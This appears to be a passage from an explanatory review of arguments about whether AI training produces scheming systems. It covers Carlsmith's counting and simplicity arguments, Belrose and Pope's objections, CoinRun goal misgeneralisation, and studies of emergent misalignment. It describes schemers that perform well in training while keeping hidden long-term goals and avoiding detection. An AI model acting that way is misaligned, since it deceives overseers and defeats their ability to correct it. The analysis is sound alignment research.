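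Carlsmith gives weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, though he describes it as "unprincipled and informal". The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters to him, because he would not give similar weight to the possibility of a system that did well in training only to get its developers a pay rise.

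### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

A related argument appeals to simplicity instead of numbers. If almost any long-term goal would make a system behave well in training, training can settle on a very simple one, whereas a non-schemer needs a goal that fits the reward. Carlsmith separates three meanings of "simple" that this argument can blur:

- A short program could reproduce the network's algorithm. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses this meaning.
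- The network uses few of its parameters to encode the algorithm.
- The hypothesis has a high prior probability. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity, because it makes simple hypotheses likely by definition.

Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by counting parameters, and estimates that a schemer's simpler goal would save few of them. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, a millionth of the model. A schemer would save even less than that, because it has to understand honesty and reward to behave well in training, so it could save parameters only in the part of the network that makes a concept into a goal.

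If the part of a model that specifies its goal works like a pointer to an entry in a list of 2⁵⁰ concepts, it needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how simplicity affects training. It is a negligible share of the network's capacity. Under a prior of 2^(−K), however, a 50-bit difference favours the simpler goal by about 10¹⁵ to 1, and more training data does not reduce these odds if both goals fit the data equally well. Carlsmith's estimate therefore rebuts the argument if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, but not if training samples programs according to their length.

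Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, a system trained on gold coins might end up maximising hydrogen, even though hydrogen never mattered in training. He doubts this would happen. One could reply that concepts important in training are easier to turn into goals, but this would also favour the intended goal and the reward itself.

### The cost of extra reasoning

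A schemer also has to reason more than other systems. It must work out that good performance serves its goal and keep checking whether the time has come to act differently. If it undermines its developers in the meantime, it must also avoid detection.

Carlsmith compares this extra computation with the saving from a simpler goal. Suppose a network can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to behave well takes ten of them. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the available computation, while leaving out a concept like honesty would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the saving from the simpler goal, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". For example, a system that reached the decision once and stored it would avoid most of the extra computation.

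The comparison also requires a way to weigh computation against parameters, and different measures lead to opposite conclusions. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, going from 10,000 steps to 10,010 adds a penalty of only about 0.001 bits, far less than the 50 bits that a simpler pointer could save. The penalty for extra reasoning matters more in a real network of limited depth, where steps used for scheming are not available for the task. There, the penalty depends on how much those steps would have improved performance, which nobody has measured.

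### The same count predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting arguments would also imply that neural networks never generalise. More functions overfit than generalise, because generalising requires a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. A counting argument would therefore predict that training produces a network that overfits.

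Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁸ functions fit the training set. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other sums right, but the trained network generalised. Limited capacity cannot explain this result. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that had nearly perfect accuracy on their training data but did no better than chance on new examples. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalised well.

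Belrose and Pope attribute the error in counting arguments for scheming to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when nothing favours one over another. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Likewise, counting goals, functions or weight settings could give three different probabilities of scheming.

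The overfitting example is a decisive objection to counting functions equally, and it applies to the strict counting argument if that argument counts functions. A better argument would be based on the volume of weight settings that produce a schemer. That would require knowing how many ways a network can implement each behaviour, which nobody can estimate for a large model. The objection does not show that scheming is improbable. Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at 0.1% or less, based partly on claims about the inductive biases of neural networks.

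One of those claims is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But a rule that responds only to a rare cue can have very low average sensitivity. For example, a rule that answers yes only when ten particular bits are all 1 has an average sensitivity of 0.02, compared with 1 for a rule that copies a single bit. A bias towards low average sensitivity therefore does not count against a system that behaves normally except in rare circumstances.

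### Counting programs instead

In replies to Belrose and Pope, defenders of counting arguments say that the count should cover programs or weight settings, not functions. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory and ignores any bits it does not need. A general rule for addition takes 100 bits and leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings of the memory implement it. A program that memorises the training answers takes 600 bits and leaves 400, which can specify anything for new inputs. The memorising programs may compute up to 2⁴⁰⁰ different functions, but together they account for only 2⁴⁰⁰ settings. Settings that implement addition therefore outnumber those that memorise by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, and the counting argument no longer predicts that networks overfit.

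One commenter uses the same idea to defend the argument for scheming. A program that reads its goal from whatever bits come next is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. If a 1,000-bit program uses 500 bits for the planning machinery that both systems share and another 50 for the intended goal, the remaining bits can be set in 2⁴⁵⁰ ways. If the goal can be anything, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible settings, provided that every goal leads the system to behave well. The ratio of 2⁵⁰ is the same as the advantage of a goal that is 50 bits shorter, so the counting and simplicity arguments are the same argument.

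This repair makes the count consistent with generalisation, but it requires strong assumptions. If the reasoning behind scheming took 80 additional bits, schemers would have only 2⁴²⁰ settings and the order would reverse. The commenter avoids this by assuming that the system can already deceive and plan for the long term. The calculation also assumes that a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope argue that such a design is wasteful, because a network that does one task well does not need machinery that could serve any goal.

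A further objection is that a goal is only a way of describing patterns in behaviour. This weakens any argument that treats goals as objects to be counted, but the original problem remains, because systems that behave identically in training can behave differently afterwards. Something other than the training data has to determine that difference, whether it is called a difference in goals or in behaviour.

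The steps of the argument depend on different kinds of simplicity:

| Step | What it needs | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Many goals would earn the same reward | only facts about behaviour in training | plausible for a system that can plan and understands its training |
| Most of the probability lies on unintended goals | a prior over functions that covers behaviour outside training | measurements exist for small networks, but not for goals |
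| A schemer's goal is simpler | program length, given what the system already knows | toy calculations that give tens of bits |
| Extra reasoning cancels that advantage | ease of training in a network of limited depth | a rough estimate |
| Training reaches such a system | ease of training | no direct test |

Random networks favour functions that compress well, but this does not show that training will find such functions. Gradient descent does not simply sample from that prior, and it can fail to reach a parity rule that has a very short program. Scheming may be hard to reach for a similar reason, because a partly formed plan to behave well for the sake of a later goal may not improve the reward. Carlsmith raises this possibility and also describes a route that avoids the problem. On that route, a system acquires a long-term goal early because the goal happens to produce good performance,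 and it begins to scheme only once it understands its training.

### A coin at the end of the level

Experiments on simpler systems can test whether a learner's bias determines its goal when the reward is consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still avoided obstacles well, so it had kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

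Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. The more often this happened, the less often agents ran past the coin. According to a reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay, random placement in a couple of per cent of episodes was enough to fix the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

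The reviewer sees this as evidence against simple counting arguments. A huge number of policies would collect the coin in the varied training levels and do something strange elsewhere, but the agents learned the intended behaviour. As with shortcuts in image classifiers, a few examples where the easy rule failed made a large difference.

*CoinRun* (2023) also reports the failure, in an agent trained on 100,000 levels. It reports that an agent learned the correct goal after it continued learning on levels with the coin in other places, without being told which actions earned a reward. Examples of new situations may therefore help even without a reward, although this result depended on a method designed for the purpose.

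The CoinRun experiments do not show which kind of simplicity produced the original preference. "Go right" is probably both a shorter program than "find the coin" and easier to learn, since moving right brings the agent closer to the reward on every training level. The experiments also give little reason to expect that varied data would prevent scheming. Moving the coin makes the two policies earn different rewards, but a capable schemer would collect the coin during training wherever it was placed.

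### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In language models, too, a narrow rule and a general one can both fit the data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small data set) to write insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with data sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

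A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give harmful answers in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions for efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits after small disturbances to them. By these measures the general solution was much easier to reach, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

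This resembles a simplicity bias, because the narrow solution needs an extra condition that limits the harmful behaviour to medicine. But efficiency and stability are properties of the weights rather than measures of program length, so the result is more direct evidence of a preference for small weight changes and robust solutions than of one for short programs.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more answers. Broad misbehaviour usually increased as training loss fell. Changing the schedule did not appear to produce a narrow solution, but they tested only one data set and one kind of intervention,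 and all the runs may have ended near the same solution.

Other groups have reproduced the effect. A common test uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gave fine-tuned models 168 prompts outside their training subject and collected eight answers to each. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training. Most answers were not misaligned, so even the "general" solution does not always produce harmful behaviour.

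Li and colleagues offer a rival explanation that does not need a general goal or an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal activity on each test prompt was to its activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of models and data sets, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures use the layer that gave the best result in each case, though the pattern held across many layers. For three of the four data sets, open-ended questions also tended to be closer to the training data, which may explain part of the correlation.

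They then changed the format of the training data without changing its content. In one case, they turned bad medical advice into code that made the same recommendations. Converting advice or chat to code, or code to advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Program length does not easily explain this, because "give harmful answers" is an equally short rule in both formats. The result better fits the theory of gradient descent, in which learning carries over between similar inputs.

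Li and colleagues also tested a claim by Soligo and colleagues that different data sets change a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were essentially unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice increased the model's misalignment. A single general solution therefore cannot account for both medical advice and insecure code in that model.

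The fine-tuned models may also have lost some of their earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. If good answers can also cause misalignment, learning from harmful examples can't be the whole explanation.

Difficulties in measuring the effect add more uncertainty. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to restore normal behaviour almost immediately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different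 ways, so two models with high overall scores have not necessarily learned the same thing, let alone the same goal.

Emergent misalignment and CoinRun both show that training can produce much broader behaviour than its designers intended if the data do not rule that behaviour out. Neither is an example of scheming, because the CoinRun agent does not plan around its training and the fine-tuned language models give harmful answers openly, as they learned to do from their training data. A direct test of the simplicity argument would need a system capable of such planning, several goals of known description length that earn the same reward, and a way to find out afterwards which goal the system acquired.
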